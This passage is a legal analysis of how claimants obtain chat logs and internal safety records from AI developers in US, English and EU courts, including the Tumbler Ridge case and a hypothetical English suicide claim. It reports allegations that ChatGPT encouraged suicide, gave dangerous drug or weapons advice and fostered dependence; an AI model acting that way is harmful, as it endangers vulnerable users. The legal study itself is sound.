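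The motion is one side's argument, and at least one of its figures looks too high. It claims that OpenAI replaced 10% of the conversations selected for the sample, or more than two million. But it attributes about one million (5%) to continued deletion and 731,402 to a processing error, which together come to just under 9%. The judge herself made the findings about the unusable redactions and the unprepared witness, and these are damaging even without the motion's figures.

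An English claimant would have had fewer ways to test Monaco's statements before trial. In the Horizon case, it took repeated letters from the claimants' solicitors to learn that Fujitsu still held old versions of its error log. An English judge can order a further witness statement, but a witness can word a written statement far more carefully than an answer to an unexpected question.

Checking the search would help without giving the claimant everyone's conversations. The developer could run search terms chosen by the claimant's expert, and an independent reviewer could then read a random sample of 2,000 conversations that the search had rejected. If 40 were relevant, that would suggest that about 2% of all the rejected conversations were relevant. If the search had rejected ten million, it would have missed about 200,000 relevant ones, and the judge could order a better search. If the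 reviewer found none, the developer would have a strong argument against any demand for the full set.

A federal judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them, whereas an English judge can draw an adverse inference without finding that intention. The news companies want the jury to hear that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations. They also want the judge to stop OpenAI relying on the 20-million sample and to make it pay for much of the work.

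The news companies count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences on these disputes. A bereaved parent could not pay for that much litigation alone, as a large newspaper can.

The claimants have also had to answer requests. OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft wanted the logs of an AI tool that the Times uses, but Wang ruled that they were neither relevant nor proportional, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025). OpenAI had more success with a motion about a study that the claimants had cited. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the claimants' lawyers had not revealed that they funded the study, and that the claimants withdrew it after the court granted the motion in October 2026.

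### The inspection machines

The news companies also wanted to find their articles in OpenAI's training data. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient way to search the data. It offered instead to let the claimants' lawyers and experts inspect the data in a room in San Francisco, on laptops it provided. The judge ordered OpenAI to set up this "sandbox", a closed computer environment where visitors could search the data on equipment that OpenAI controlled.

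The claimants reported nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI refused to install some of the claimants' software and shut down searches that were already running. In November, OpenAI's engineers erased all the programs and search results on one of the claimants' two machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but the claimants could not rely on it without the original folders and file names. They said at the time that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the claimants had requested. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

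Supervised inspection can still work, but the court order needs to specify what software the expert can install, who may restart or change a machine, and how much notice they must give. The developer should not be able to read or delete the expert's backup. These precautions would take little effort compared with repeating the work, on which the claimants said they had spent roughly 150 hours or more.

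### The Tumbler Ridge chats

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not alert the police, and she opened another account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in California.

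None of the claimants took part in the conversations their claims depend on. In most chatbot cases, the injured user or a relative may be able to retrieve the chats from an account or a phone. Here the claimants needed records of what a stranger had told the company. They evidently obtained the logs, because they planned to quote them at length in revised claims. OpenAI wanted the court to keep the logs secret from everyone else.

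On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations from the public, and set their release for 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to give specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual right of access, and had not done so. Corley thought a "blanket" request was particularly inappropriate when the press had already published many of the conversations.

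Corley did allow some redactions the claimants requested. Passages containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons will stay out of the public file while the two sides prepare a narrow proposal for sealing them. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some identifying details will also remain hidden. But Corley refused the claimants' request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the case.

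She also rejected OpenAI's arguments based on other people's interests. OpenAI mentioned the Canadian police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy. It referred vaguely to British Columbia's privacy law, but the province itself opposed sealing the logs, and nobody from the province had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more since the motions were filed. A developer is entitled to speak up for users who don't know that a court is considering their chats, but the argument is much weaker when the people and public bodies concerned know about the case and haven't objected.

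OpenAI's last argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that generally prohibits companies from revealing the contents of users' electronic communications. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. The Act applies easily to email because the company carries messages between people. With a chatbot, the company's own system receives the message and writes the reply, so OpenAI looks more like a party to the conversation than a carrier. Her ruling still allows a developer to make a better argument, particularly if its chatbot also delivers messages between people.

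The same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, took a similar approach in a copyright case against Anthropic. Its *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) starts from the public's right to know.

### The search for internal safety records

The Tumbler Ridge chats can show what ChatGPT told the shooter, but not why OpenAI banned her first account without calling the police or how she was able to open another. To find that out, the claimants would need the filter's scores, the notes of anyone who reviewed the account, the company's rules for contacting the police and any record of the decision. Corley's reported ruling covers only the chats, and by early December there was no public sign that the claimants had obtained these internal records.

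Other claimants are at a similar stage. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that brings cases against technology companies, announced three more suits in October. One concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide, and the others concern two people who say months of conversation with ChatGPT caused psychosis. The organisation expects these suits to join the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a group of claims that a San Francisco court is managing together. The suits challenge the design and release of the model GPT-4o, so the most useful evidence would be test results, records of the release decision and staff discussions about whether the model encouraged dependence. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a June 2026 suit in which a mother also blames the chatbot's design.

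Most of these families have had to start with the chats and whatever OpenAI has published. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. They later compared versions of OpenAI's public rules for its models and alleged that the company had weakened its protections against suicide. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. The full logs could support either side, because repeated warnings may show that the safeguards worked or that the system detected the danger and continued the conversation.

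Broad American discovery can also be hard on bereaved families. OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of people who attended their son's memorial, along with any photographs, videos and eulogies. A developer may have a legitimate reason to look for other causes of a death, but it could ask about the person's health and relationships without asking who attended the memorial. An English judge would probably refuse a request like OpenAI's unless the developer could link it to a disputed issue.

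Some suits may end before the claimants see any of OpenAI's internal records. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her claim, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's records would show what it knew, but she will not be able to use them if the judge decides that it had no duty even on the facts she alleges.

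In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the copyright claimants parts of a journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). As ChatGPT Is Eating the World notes, the journal had come to light in Elon Musk's separate lawsuit against Altman. The copyright claimants could therefore ask for it by name, a great advantage over guessing what a developer keeps.

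### Other users' privacy in an English court

English law doesn't allow a party to withhold a relevant document just because it contains someone else's personal information. In Durham County Council v Dunn (2012), a man who alleged assaults at a young people's home wanted records that mentioned other people. The Court of Appeal held that data protection law did not create a separate exemption from disclosure. A judge must weigh the claimant's right to a fair trial against other people's right to privacy, and can order redactions or limit who reads the documents.

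The Tumbler Ridge chats would easily pass this test because they come from one person, they are central to the claim and no other record could replace them. UK data protection law covers only living people, so it would not protect the shooter's information, though it would protect what she wrote about a surviving relative or friend.

A request for 20 million strangers' conversations would be much harder to justify in an English injury claim. Stein's point that users had chosen to share their chats with OpenAI would probably matter less, because English law accepts that people can tell a company something and still expect it to stay private. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations, so a random sample of 20 million would also very likely miss any particular earlier incident.

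A claimant who wanted to prove that a chatbot had given the same dangerous advice before should ask for a targeted search. The developer could look for conversations that mentioned the two medicines and received a high danger score, remove identifying details, and let only the lawyers and experts read the results. A judge might allow the expert to read every conversation if the search found 300, but if it found 300,000, a count and a sample of a few hundred would probably be enough.

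### Why one family's evidence may not help the next

Rule 31.22 of the Civil Procedure Rules lets people use disclosed documents only for the case in which they received them. They may use a document for other purposes if it was read out or referred to at a public hearing, if the judge read it for such a hearing, if the court gives permission, or if the party that disclosed it and its owner both agree.

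Suppose two families, the Clarkes and the Patels, each lose a teenage son after long conversations with the same version of a chatbot. The Clarkes sue first. The developer discloses an email in which its safety team asks for a stronger filter for teenagers and a manager refuses because the launch is a week away. Six months before trial, the developer makes a good offer and the Clarkes settle. No court has held a public hearing about the email.

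The Clarkes can't give the email to the Patels or tell them what it says. If the two families have the same solicitor, she can't use it to draft the Patels' claim or to advise them that their case is strong, even though she remembers it. The Patels can sue and seek disclosure, and the developer should then have to disclose the email again. But they must first decide whether they can afford to sue, set out what the developer did wrong and perhaps consider a low offer, all without the best evidence. If they give up, other people may never learn about the email.

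The Clarkes could ask the court for permission to share the email. In Crest Homes v Marks (1987), the House of Lords held that permission requires special circumstances and must not cause injustice to the party that disclosed the documents. It allowed their use in a second case between the same opponents, partly because it was little more than an accident that there were two cases instead of one. The Patels could argue that their claim involves the same version and that the developer would have to disclose the email to them anyway. But the Clarkes would have to apply after their own case had ended, and the settlement may require them to return the documents and say nothing.

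The restriction is justified because a court forces the developer to hand over private documents, including ones that damage its case, and in return limits what the other side can do with them. Without that protection, a company might write less down, fight harder over every request or see a competitor obtain its confidential safety tests. The restriction also protects claimants, who may have to disclose medical records and family messages.

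American federal courts have no equivalent automatic restriction. The judge usually makes a protective order, often agreed by both sides, that controls who can see confidential documents and how they can use them. In Foltz v State Farm (2003), the federal appeal court that covers California strongly favoured letting people in related lawsuits use each other's discovery, because it avoids repeated work. A judge can still refuse or attach conditions, but the Patels would have a much better chance of getting the email before the Clarkes' case was over.

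The best English solution is to bring the claims together. Under a group litigation order of the kind used in the diesel cases, when a party discloses a document on a common issue, everyone on the group's register is entitled to it, including people who join later, unless the judge decides otherwise. If the Clarkes and the Patels were both on the register, the Patels would still be entitled to the email after the settlement. But a court is unlikely to make such an order for only two families, and the Patels may not know that the Clarkes exist.

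### What the public could read in England

Once the defendants have responded, anyone can normally get each side's formal statement of its case from an English court, although a judge can restrict access. A family that quoted a disclosed chat in its particulars of claim could therefore make the quoted part public before trial. Most disclosed documents never reach the court file, so a journalist could not get them this way.

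A court can also let outsiders see documents that the parties have placed before a judge and referred to at a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled this way in Cape v Dring (2019), after a support group for asbestos victims asked for the papers from a trial that had settled before judgment, partly because they might help other victims. The applicant must explain why she wants the documents and how their release would serve open justice, which includes helping the public to understand and scrutinise the courts' work. The judge then weighs this against any harm to privacy, trade secrets or national security, and considers how much work the release would involve.

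An English applicant therefore has to justify access, whereas in Corley's court OpenAI had to justify keeping the shooter's chats secret. The Patels could use Cape v Dring if the email had come up at a hearing in the Clarkes' case, but not if the Clarkes settled before any hearing about it. Wanting to find evidence for another claim might not be enough by itself to justify access either.

A pilot that began in January 2026 makes access easier in some commercial cases. In the Commercial Court, the London Circuit Commercial Court and the Financial List, the parties must put their written arguments, witness statements and expert reports on the public court file soon after using them at a public hearing. A judge can also add documents needed to understand the hearing, or restrict access to sensitive material, such as instructions for making a weapon. The pilot could let the public see the evidence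 in a business's claim over a faulty AI purchasing agent. It does not cover ordinary injury and death claims, so the Patels would still have to apply under Cape v Dring.

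## The European Union's disclosure rule for defective products

From 9 December 2026, a company that refuses to disclose evidence about its AI product to a court in the European Union risks a presumption that the product was defective. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets this rule, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, and counts software as a product. English law has no equivalent presumption, but it requires defendants to search more thoroughly for documents the claimant does not know about.

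A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so injured people will rely on their own country's version. The new directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products, so most AI systems already in use will be outside the new rules at first. Under the preamble, software counts as newly available when an update, or the system's own continued learning, substantially changes it. A claimant could argue that a major upgrade in 2027 brings a 2025 chatbot under the new rules, but no court has yet decided this.

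Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The Directive does not cover property used only for work or purely financial loss, so the wholesaler whose AI agent bought £2 million of unwanted stock could not claim. It covers a free chatbot that a company supplies as part of its business, but not open-source software developed and supplied outside any business.

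### What the claimant has to prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and whether the product can keep learning after release.

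Liability for a defective product does not depend on what anyone knew, so some records matter less than in an English negligence claim. A developer could argue that it therefore need not disclose staff emails about a known fault. But the emails may still help to show that the fault existed. They would also matter if the developer used the "development risk" defence, which requires it to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An engineer's email describing the defect six months before the injury would seriously weaken that defence.

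Chatbot claims face another difficulty because the preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product". The EU's Court of Justice similarly held under the old directive, in VI v Krone-Verlag (2021), that inaccurate advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. A developer might argue that a chatbot's inaccurate answer likewise does not make the chatbot defective. The claimant's best reply is that the defect is in the software that produced the answer, and the Directive expressly covers software.

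### Article 9 step by step

Suppose the man who bled after a chatbot told him he could take ibuprofen with warfarin lived in Munich, and the chatbot was released in 2027. To get disclosure under Article 9, he would have to sue and then present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. His conversation, prescription and hospital records should be enough, and he would not need to explain how the model worked.

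According to the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) in *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the official explanation of the German bill treats a claim as plausible if the facts alleged would justify compensation. The DIHK also points out that the Directive does not specify how precisely a claimant must identify the evidence. It wanted the German law to adopt an existing requirement that claimants be specific. That would prevent some speculative requests, but it would disadvantage a claimant who doesn't know what the developer calls its test database.

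Once the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". An importer or EU representative can be liable alongside a manufacturer outside the EU, but it might not have access to the American developer's test results, so the Munich claimant should sue the developer as well. The developer can also ask him for evidence if it shows that it needs this for its defence, which might reasonably include his medical records or the rest of the conversation.

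The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, considering the legitimate interests of everyone concerned, including people outside the case. A request for results showing how one version of the chatbot handled dangerous drug combinations should meet this test, but a request for every user's medical conversations should not.

Courts can order the disclosure of trade secrets but must have the power to protect them during and after the case. Under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill as introduced in February, a judge can classify information as secret and restrict its use, but at least one individual from each side and that side's lawyers must still be able to see it. The DIHK calls this inadequate because the maximum fine for misuse is €100,000, which may be much less than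 the secret is worth. It would prefer a rule modelled on Austrian law, under which a court could show the secret only to its own expert, who would write the court a summary that leaves it out. The German rule is closer to English practice, where judges very rarely exclude a party completely from important evidence at trial.

The DIHK also fears that a competitor could use a product liability claim to obtain secrets. This seems unlikely to happen often, because the competitor would need the cooperation of an injured person or somebody entitled to claim for one.

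Finally, the court can order a party to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws, explains that the party may have to compile or classify the material instead of handing over existing documents. The developer might have to turn 40,000 lines of test output into a table showing each drug combination, the chatbot's answer and whether the filter blocked it. The claimant's expert should also receive the original output, since a mistake in the table could hide the relevant result.

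In some ways Article 9 gives claimants less than English disclosure. It does not make a defendant list documents that harm its case unless the claimant requests them, and it applies only after the claim has begun, although countries can keep their existing pre-trial disclosure rules. But Reed Smith notes that in many EU countries privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers. What an engineer tells an in-house lawyer about a failed test could therefore be open to disclosure there but privileged in England.

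### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10 contains five presumptions that can help the claimant.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | The developer withholds its drug-combination tests |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | A medical chatbot lacks a safeguard that the law requires |
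| An obvious malfunction causes the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect | A dosing app displays 50 tablets instead of 5 |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | A patient bleeds after a filter misses a warning about blood thinners |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can explain why the model gave the answer |

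The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Even if a company fails to disclose, the claimant still has to prove damage and causation, so the DIHK goes too far when it writes that the company then loses the case. The Munich developer could argue, for instance, that the man took the ibuprofen before he asked the chatbot about it.

Under the German bill, the first presumption applies when a defendant breaches a court order. This is fairer to a developer with a reasonable objection, since it can wait for the judge's ruling without penalty. But it would not punish an early denial like the Post Office's in the Horizon dispute. Well before any judge had ordered disclosure of the error log, the Post Office's solicitors questioned whether the log existed.

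The presumption is also better at deterring open refusal than concealment. If the developer discloses nine test reports and hides a tenth, the claimant has to discover that the tenth exists before asking the court to apply the presumption. Logs that the developer deleted before the claim are also a problem, because they are no longer at the developer's disposal.

The presumption for excessive difficulty could help when the evidence is missing or nobody can interpret it. One example in the preamble is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that the difficulty is excessive, but need not prove it or describe how the system works. He must still show that the defect or causal link is likely. If his expert ran the same version 300 times and it gave the dangerous answer 20 times, that would be much better evidence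 than his screenshot alone.

### Pressure to settle weak claims

Businesses object that presumptions like these push companies to settle weak claims. Suppose a developer faces a €40,000 claim that it thinks has a 10% chance of success. Its expected liability is €4,000, but if disclosure and experts would cost €150,000, paying the claimant €30,000 is cheaper than winning. If the developer refuses disclosure to save money, the court may presume that its product was defective.

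Most of the pressure in this example comes from the cost of disclosure, which English defendants face even without a presumption. The best reply to the objection is that a court should not order a €150,000 search for a €40,000 claim. It could instead order the developer to export one set of test results, which might cost €3,000. A developer that complies does not face the non-disclosure presumption, and good results would help it defend the claim.

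This reply is weaker for the excessive-difficulty presumption, which can apply even after full disclosure. If judges decided that every large model was too complex for a claimant to understand, developers would often have to prove that their products were not defective. The requirement to show that a defect is likely should screen out the weakest claims, but its effect will depend on how strictly judges apply it. There are no cases under the new rules yet, so there is no evidence of how many weak claims companies will settle.

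The DIHK also expects companies to spend more on documentation. It argues that a record of a failed test could count against a manufacturer that did not also record what it changed afterwards. Much of this documentation is worth keeping for an AI developer anyway. If a model missed 12 of 80 dangerous drug combinations, the developer should want a record showing that retraining fixed 11 of them and a new filter blocked the last. Keeping such records would be harder for a company with five employees than for a large developer.

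The German government expects the disclosure rules to cost companies about €26,000 a year in total, and the courts about €35,000. Searching one large AI developer's records could easily cost more than €26,000, so the government presumably expects very few disclosure orders, or very small ones.

### Which countries have adopted it

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws, and many will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known public progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany has since finished, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian software maker. The table shows the latest known position in eight countries.

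| Country | Progress | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Parliament adopted the law on 16 December 2025 | Limits the development risk defence for medicines |
| Lithuania | Parliament adopted the law on 25 June 2026 | Takes effect on 9 December |
| Croatia | Completed its changes on 7 July 2026 | Amends its existing law on civil obligations |
| Germany | Parliament passed the law on 8 October 2026, and it was published on 27 October | Replaces its 1989 product liability law |
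| Sweden | A parliamentary committee backed the bill in November 2026 | Proposed start on 1 January 2027 |
| Austria | Consultation on a draft ended on 12 November 2026 | No government bill by 4 December |
| Belgium | Draft law by late summer 2026 | Government accepts that the disclosure duty goes beyond its existing rules |
| Finland | Draft law by late summer 2026 | Keeps its long-standing exclusion of the development risk defence |

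The Swedish date comes from Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a notice from the Swedish parliament.

EU countries generally can't make their rules stricter or more lenient than the Directive's, but some are writing new disclosure rules while others rely at least partly on existing procedure. Reed Smith says the Swedish and Finnish proposals word the "excessive difficulties" requirement less strictly, which might make the presumption that depends on it easier to obtain. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

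A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so claimants cannot rely on it against a company if their country is late in writing it into national law. An Austrian injured by a new chatbot in January 2027 might have to sue under the old law, which judges would interpret in line with the Directive as far as they could. If that failed, the claimant might be able to seek compensation from the Austrian state for its delay.

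### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for fault-based claims under national law. It would have covered some claims that the product rules do not, such as claims for purely financial loss or discrimination and claims against businesses that use AI systems.

Article 3 of the proposal would have let a court order a company to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. High-risk systems are those that the EU's AI Act regulates most strictly, such as systems that sort job applications or assess borrowers. An injured person could have applied for disclosure before suing if the company had already refused a request and the claim was plausible. A claimant who had already sued would first have had to make all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant.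 If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

The early application would have helped someone decide whether a claim was worth the expense. But limiting the rule to high-risk systems would have excluded many ordinary chatbots, even when the injury was serious.

Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, criticised this proposal and the draft product rules as a "half-hearted approach" because both relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He called the distinction between the proposal's fault-based liability and the product rules' strict liability fictional. He proposed a single EU regulation with truly strict liability for high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as self-driving vehicles and medical AI. Systems that inevitably disadvantage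 some people, such as credit scoring, would face only rebuttable presumptions. Under such strict liability, an injured patient would have much less need to search a developer's files for evidence of a mistake, but would still need logs to prove what the system did.

The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

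The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it does not give an injured person a right to compensation. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, connects the renewed debate with recent incidents involving AI agents, including harm during testing. The product rules might not cover harm during testing, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it had not released the product for sale or use.

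### The AI Act's record-keeping duties

A disclosure rule cannot produce records that nobody made. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring high-risk systems to log events automatically. The systems' developers and business users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Developers must also prepare technical documentation on matters such as design, data and testing, and keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market.

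Most of these duties have not started. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the EU postponed them this year because the technical standards and procedures for checking compliance were not ready. They will now start in December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2028 for certain systems built into regulated products.

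Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots, have had a separate duty to document how they train and test new models, including evaluation results. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They have until August 2027 to do the same for models released before August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also document and report serious incidents.

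These records go to regulators, not to injured people. But once they exist, a court can order their disclosure under Article 9. An English claimant could seek them too if the defendant controls them, so the EU's rules may improve the evidence available in England.

The log requirement has two gaps. It applies to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is not usually one, even if people ask it about their medicines. The six-month minimum is also short compared with the three years that the product rules allow for starting a claim, which run from when the injured person knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. If the Munich claimant first wrote to the developer eight months after his injury, the developer could already have deleted even a high-risk system's logs without breaching the minimum.

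A court can still presume a defect if the developer failed to build in the required logging, which the preamble gives as an example of breaking a mandatory safety rule. The presumption would not obviously apply to a developer that built the logging correctly but deleted the logs after six months.

### The position in England

England's strict liability law is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 directive. It defines a product as goods or electricity and does not mention software. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a legal statement on AI liability, which is influential but does not bind judges. According to Clyde & Co, the taskforce thought the Act could cover an AI-enabled smart fridge but was unlikely to cover stand-alone software. The Act would therefore probably cover an AI system built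 into an insulin pump but not the same system in a phone app.

Someone injured by an app would normally have to prove negligence instead. In either kind of claim, an English judge could draw an adverse inference if the developer withheld evidence, but would not have to.

England could copy Article 10, but the excessive-difficulty presumption might make less difference than it will in Germany. A German judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, so a claimant there benefits from having to show only that it is likely. An English claimant already wins a disputed point by showing that it is more likely than not. The presumption would help only if English judges took "likely" to mean less than that. The presumption for non-disclosure would be a bigger change, because it would replace the judge's discretion with a definite consequence.

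The Law Commission began a review of the 1987 Act in 2025, partly to consider whether it suits software and AI, and planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026. Parliament would still have to legislate before any recommendation could help a claimant. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the new Directive by 9 December 2026 even though it is outside the EU, according to *Transposition Time*, an account of national progress by the law firm CMS. Someone injured by an app in Belfast could therefore benefit from the Directive's presumptions, while someone injured by the same app in Liverpool could not.

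## A death claim against an American AI developer in the English courts

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had sued an AI developer in England over a death linked to a chatbot. Families from other countries have sued in American courts instead. A Canadian mother did so in June, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued in California, alleging that ChatGPT had planned how she should reduce her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. *Chatbot-related harm*, by the English barrister Lee, describes only American cases. A hypothetical claim can show how the English rules would apply.

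Owen Hartley, his family and the developer are invented. Owen was a 17-year-old from Sheffield who began talking to a general-purpose chatbot in August 2025, first about homework and later about feeling hopeless. He died by suicide on 9 March 2026. His parents found some of the conversations on his phone. They believe the chatbot made his illness worse and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. The developer, a large Californian company, says the chatbot urged him 38 times to seek help, that he told it he was writing a story, and that he was ill before he opened the account. The developer replaced version 7 of its model with version 8 between August and Owen's death.

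### What the Hartleys would have to prove

With no English judgment to follow, the Hartleys' lawyers would probably start with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, which six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, drafted. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce, chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice, published it on 7 July 2026. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters, says in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

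The taskforce expects negligence to be the main basis for claims when no contract settles who is liable. The Hartleys would have to show that the developer owed Owen a duty of care, that it fell below a reasonable standard, that this caused his death, and that harm of this kind was foreseeable.

The first major dispute would be over whether the developer owed Owen a duty of care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the statement, explains that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Someone who builds a narrower product is more exposed to liability. Owen's developer did both, training the model and running the chatbot he used. It would stress how many things people do with the model. The Hartleys would answer that lonely teenagers obviously confide in chatbots, and that the developer knew it. According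 to Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the taskforce accepts that a duty may arise when foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm.

The developer's own safety work could count against it. The taskforce thinks a company that has issued updates to reduce a risk is more likely to have taken on a duty. A&O Shearman see an obvious danger that this will discourage updates, but they think companies would run a greater risk by leaving a known problem unfixed.

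To decide whether the developer breached its duty, a judge would look at industry guidance, expert evidence and how the developer tested the chatbot. The claim might not succeed if a reasonable programmer would have found the chatbot's failure very hard to predict.

Causation is probably the hardest element to prove. The taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different safeguards, and supervised testing on the developer's computers would allow this. But a simulation can show only what the chatbot would have said to Owen, so a psychiatrist would still have to give an opinion on what Owen would have done. If the judge thought he would have had a 45% chance of surviving with better safeguards, his parents would ordinarily get nothing for his death, because they have to show that his survival was more likely than not.

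The taskforce mentions ways to relax that rule. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to one injury, a claimant may need to prove only that the defendant made a material contribution. This could help if a clinic had also treated Owen negligently. It would less obviously help if the other causes were his illness and trouble at school, because neither is a party in breach of duty.

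Owen's act would not necessarily defeat the claim. In Corr v IBC Vehicles (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a man who had become severely depressed after an accident at work. The developer could ask the court to reduce the damages because Owen was partly at fault, but Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the taskforce considers a finding of fault less likely for non-commercial users.

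Each element needs its own request for records:

| What the Hartleys must prove | What they should ask for |
|---|---|
| The developer could foresee that distressed teenagers would rely on the chatbot | Reports from the year before Owen's death estimating how many users under 18 discussed suicide or self-harm |
| Its testing was inadequate | Plans, scored results and release approvals for self-harm tests of versions 7 and 8, including tests of conversations longer than 50 messages |
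| A reasonable precaution was available | Proposals from that year to end such conversations or pass them to a person, and the decisions on them |
| The chatbot contributed to his death | Owen's full conversations, with the model version, hidden instructions, filter scores and any notes by human reviewers |
| Harm of this kind was foreseeable | The register of earlier reports of self-harm by users, without names |
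| Any gap in the evidence is the developer's fault | The deletion settings for Owen's account and a record of what the developer deleted |

The last request matters because, as Mandagere explains, the approach in Keefe, the seaman's hearing claim, could apply to anything the developer should have recorded but didn't.

The developer could also fairly ask for Owen's medical and school records, his messages to friends and a list of the other websites he used. In a real case, the coroner's report *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025) found that exposure to an online forum had contributed to a 16-year-old boy's suicide. If Owen had used a similar forum, his parents would have to disclose the evidence of it on his phone.

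### Saving the records

The Hartleys' solicitor should send a preservation letter within days, before knowing whether there is a good claim. The letter should cover Owen's conversations, copies of versions 7 and 8, the filter scores, the safety team's messages and anything held by a contractor that reviewed flagged chats. The parents should keep Owen's phone unaltered and have a specialist copy it.

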